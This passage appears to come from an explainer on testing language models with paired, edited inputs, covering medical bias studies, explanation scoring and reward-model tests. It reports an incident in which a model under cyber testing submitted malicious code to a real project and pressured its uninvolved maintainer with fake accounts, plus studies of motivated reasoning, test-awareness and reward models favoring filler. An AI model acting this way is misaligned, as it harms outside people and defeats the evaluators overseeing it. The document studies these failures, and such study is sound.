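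Some studies combine the runs into a majority vote, which can hide an effect. If an edit lowers the approval rate from 99% to 90%, the majority of three runs will still favor approval 97% of the time, so a 9-point drop will look like a drop of less than 3 points.

### Gender, tone and format in medical questions

Medicine suits these tests because doctors can read the same edited cases as the models. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on whether a patient should manage at home, see a clinician in person, or receive a test, referral or other medical resource. They swapped or removed the patient's gender and made the tone of some messages more colorful or more uncertain. Ten doctors judged a subset of the cases, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. The researchers took the majority answer of three doctors on the original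 version as correct.

On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the correct answers 91.7% of the time and the doctors 90.5%. The doctors' figure is probably too high, because they helped set those answers. When three people vote on a yes-or-no question, at least two always agree with the majority. On cases rewritten in a colorful tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points and Qwen2.5's by about 16. Only cases from two of the four sources received tone edits, so part of these drops may come from those cases being harder.

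A stricter analysis compared each edited case with its original and kept only cases where the doctors' majority answer stayed the same. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the four edits.

| Who answered | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

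(The paper's figures for the three separate questions imply a drop of 10.9 for DeepSeek, so one of its numbers may be a misprint.)

The doctors' answers were stable mostly because of how the researchers chose the cases. The models' drops are more informative. Random variation between runs would affect both versions equally, so it can't explain an average drop of 13 points. But none of the four edits was a neutral rewrite, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the tone or gender and how much from having GPT-4o rewrite the text. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an edit can change something clinically relevant even if the doctors' yes-or-no answer stays the same. All five models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may be steadier.

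An earlier study shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked four models and 36 medical students the same three questions, using 800 versions of clinical cases. They concluded that the models were more sensitive than people to gender and style. They measured stability with mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original case reveals about the answer to the edited one.

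This measure gives low scores to anyone who nearly always gives the same answer. A model that recommends managing at home in 2% of cases and never changes its answer after an edit would have a mutual information of about 0.10. A student who recommends it in 40% of cases and changes one answer in ten would score 0.35 and look far more stable. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so their low scores may be weak evidence about sensitivity. The 2026 study, which measured accuracy, is better evidence for the same conclusion.

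Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues also tested format by turning cases into conversations between a simulated doctor and patient, and then into summaries of what the patient had said. This time the models' answers didn't change, but the students recommended fewer resources and more care at home. The students also agreed with one another less about the summaries than about the original cases. Format shouldn't matter in itself, but a conversation or summary may leave out symptoms. If so, the students may have been right to change their answers, and the models may have failed to respond to missing information.

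It is similarly hard to decide which details of a patient's background should affect a model's recommendations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes work by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical information but different social details. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes, although income shouldn't affect whether a scan is medically useful. But a doctor might reasonably ask where a homeless patient will recover before recommending rest at home, so experts need to say for each question which details must not affect the answer.

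The effects also depend on the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication. If a model passes a gender test on referrals, the analyst still has to test it on pain relief. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported in April 2026 that the way a user phrases a request also affects sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

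### When a fact should change the behavior

A model can also fail by ignoring a detail that should matter. One example occurred in July 2026, while UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

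During the incident, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", which suggested that it had attacked them because it took them for simulated characters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with different information.

When a long task produces too much text, a summary replaces the model's record of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They tested nine levels, from no added statements to all 16, and ran the model 25 times at each level. Another model simulated the responses of the outside world, so nothing reached the real internet.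 In separate runs, they stopped the task and asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the scope of the test and whether it would harm a real person.

The direct answers changed as anyone would expect. After about four additions, the model usually answered that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But its behavior didn't change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing or attempting a harmful action as continuing. With only 25 runs, the true rate could be as low as about 89%, at 95% confidence, but the gap between answers and actions is far too large to be chance.

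In a further test, the researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, and the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This positive control shows that the model used the summary and that information in it could change what the model did. Yet facts that should have had the same effect as the prohibition stopped no attacks. The three attacks despite the prohibition are still worrying, although instructions about scope would normally come from the user or the system's operator, and a model might give less weight to a note in its own summary.

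The facts may have had some influence that the test couldn't detect, although only the decision matters to the maintainer. When the attack rate starts at 100%, an addition can weaken the tendency to attack without preventing any attacks. Similarly, the postcode flag lowered R's score, but R still got the loan.

Other models showed a similar gap between judgment and action. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people, while Claude Opus 5.5 never continued. The size of the gap depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). An analyst who compares a model's judgments with its actions should ask in several ways, because the judgments are also sensitive to wording.

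Some models may also behave well because they suspect they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8%, and the three other Claude models in 1% or less. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). The newer Claude models raised this possibility much more often, so the researchers can't tell whether those models are safer or just better at recognizing such tests.

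GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning included the correct statement that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It might act differently if it treated them as real, so the researchers excluded it from the main comparison in the replay. An altered input is realistic for a language model only if the model doesn't treat it as artificial, so the analyst should search the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion and report how common they are.

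### Do stated reasons predict behavior?

The reason a model gives for an answer can serve as a rule for predicting its answers to counterfactual inputs. If the bank's model gives the applicant's debt as the reason for refusing a letter, then a much smaller debt should lead to approval, and a different address should make no difference. To test the explanation, someone who hasn't seen the model's other answers uses it to predict the answer to each edited version of the letter. The analyst then gives the edited letters to the model and counts the correct predictions.

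This count needs a baseline, because most edits don't change the answer. If 20 of 100 edits change it, someone who always predicts "no change" will be right 80% of the time without reading any explanations. It is more informative to report both the share of predicted changes that happened and the share of actual changes that the explanations predicted.

As with factual rules, a failed prediction doesn't always mean that the stated reason was false, because a second reason, such as missed payments, may be enough for refusal on its own. Omitting a decisive detail is a more serious fault, as when the explanation cites the debt but the model approves the same letter with a different address.

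The reason Mythos 5 gave for its attack fails by this standard. If the model had attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, strong evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. However, when Järviniemi and colleagues asked about the maintainer after every turn of the replay, the model answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. The gap between judgment and behavior may therefore come partly from comparing the model's initial answers with its later actions.

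The researchers also examined the arguments models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 types they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human developers have such files. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of simulation, although that was the actual year. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model tested.

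Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reasons toward whatever conclusion lets it finish its task. The pattern fits, but a bad argument is easier to spot when its conclusion is false, as it was here because the maintainer was real. A paired test would help here too. The researchers could build matching scenarios in which the maintainer really is part of the exercise and check whether the errors still all point the same way.

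Some attacks had no such justification to test. Depending on the model, models explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they continued the attack. An analyst who read only the reasoning would often find nothing to object to, because it never mentioned possible harm.

### Scoring explanations against experts' criteria

Experts can also judge a model's explanations directly. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) automates this for seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, such as predicting whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Ten experts approved lists of criteria for the tasks. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes the condition more likely to progress quickly.

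A language model then scores each explanation in four steps. It splits the explanation into separate claims, and rejects those that have no basis in the input or don't help to explain the prediction. It groups the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to and scores each group 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match or 0 for none. Each claim receives the highest score of any group it belongs to, and the explanation's score is

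T-FIX score = (sum of the claims' scores) / (number of claims),

with rejected claims counting as 0. An explanation with two complete matches, one partial match, one irrelevant claim and one invented claim would score 2.5/5, or 0.50.

Six models available in January 2026 typically scored between 0.63 and 0.91 in cosmology and psychology, but between 0.22 and 0.68 in medicine. Whether 0.40 is a poor score for sepsis depends on the expert ceiling, which here would be the score of doctors' own explanations. Asking the models to reason step by step or to question themselves didn't consistently help.

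Havaldar and colleagues then compared the scores with the accuracy of the models' predictions. Most of the correlations were weak or not statistically significant, although the tests could have detected a moderate correlation. Accurate predictions and explanations that would satisfy an expert therefore don't reliably occur together.

The score measures agreement rather than fidelity, because the scoring model processes only text and nobody reruns the original model on changed inputs. A model could predict sepsis from a shortcut, such as how often staff ordered blood tests, and then generate a textbook explanation about fever and heart rate. That explanation would score well, while an accurate explanation citing the number of tests would score badly. The step that rejects irrelevant claims doesn't solve this, because it checks only whether a claim would make sense as a reason for the prediction.

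Paired prompts can supply the missing test of whether the inputs an explanation cites affect the prediction. If an explanation cites a temperature of 102°F (39°C), the analyst changes it to a normal temperature and checks whether the predicted risk falls. The analyst could do this for the claims that best match the experts' criteria and report, alongside the T-FIX score, the share of those claims that affect the prediction.

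Two features of the method also make the agreement itself harder to interpret. First, because the method divides by the number of claims, an explanation with one perfect claim scores 1 even if it omits everything else an expert would mention. Second, a language model drafted the experts' criteria from published research, and the experts left about 90% of them unchanged. The drafts may have been good, but they may also have swayed the experts, so the scores may partly measure how well language models agree with a list that another language model wrote.

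### Editing answers for a reward model

Paired edits are also useful for testing reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so if a reward model gives higher scores for the wrong attribute, the language model can learn to produce answers with that attribute.

To test a reward model, the analyst keeps the question fixed and edits the answer. People state beforehand which edits should raise the score, such as correcting an error, and which should not, such as adding filler or agreeing with the user's mistaken opinion. Most reward models give the same answer the same score every time, so repeated runs are usually unnecessary.

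The scores have no natural unit, but many reward models learn from people's choices between two answers, A and B, and this gives the difference a meaning:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a reward model gives a short, correct answer a score of 1.2, the same answer with a factual error 0.4, and the wrong answer padded with polite filler 1.5. Correcting the error raises the score by 0.8, as people would expect, and implies that 69% of people would prefer the corrected version. But padding the wrong answer raises its score by 1.1, an effect that a test that only corrected errors would miss. The model therefore ranks the padded wrong answer above the short correct one, with an implied preference of 57%.

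Comparing the average scores of long and short answers wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because long answers may also contain more useful information. If a language model lengthens an answer, the rewrite may also be smoother or more polite. To reduce this problem, the analyst can have the model shorten a long answer, then lengthen the shortened version, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. Both have passed through the same rewriter, so the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. The analyst still has to check that both rewrites preserve the original facts.

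Small effects deserve more attention here than in the loan model. A bank just applies its model to the applications it receives, but training repeatedly pushes a language model towards whatever scores higher. If filler raises scores even slightly, training could gradually make most answers longer.

The same test could help explain the Mythos 5 incident. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions, but they could not check this without details of the training process. Anthropic could take records of tasks in which a model stops because its target might be real, and edit them so that the model finds an excuse and finishes the task. If whatever graded the model during training scored the edited records higher than the originals, that would support the suspicion.
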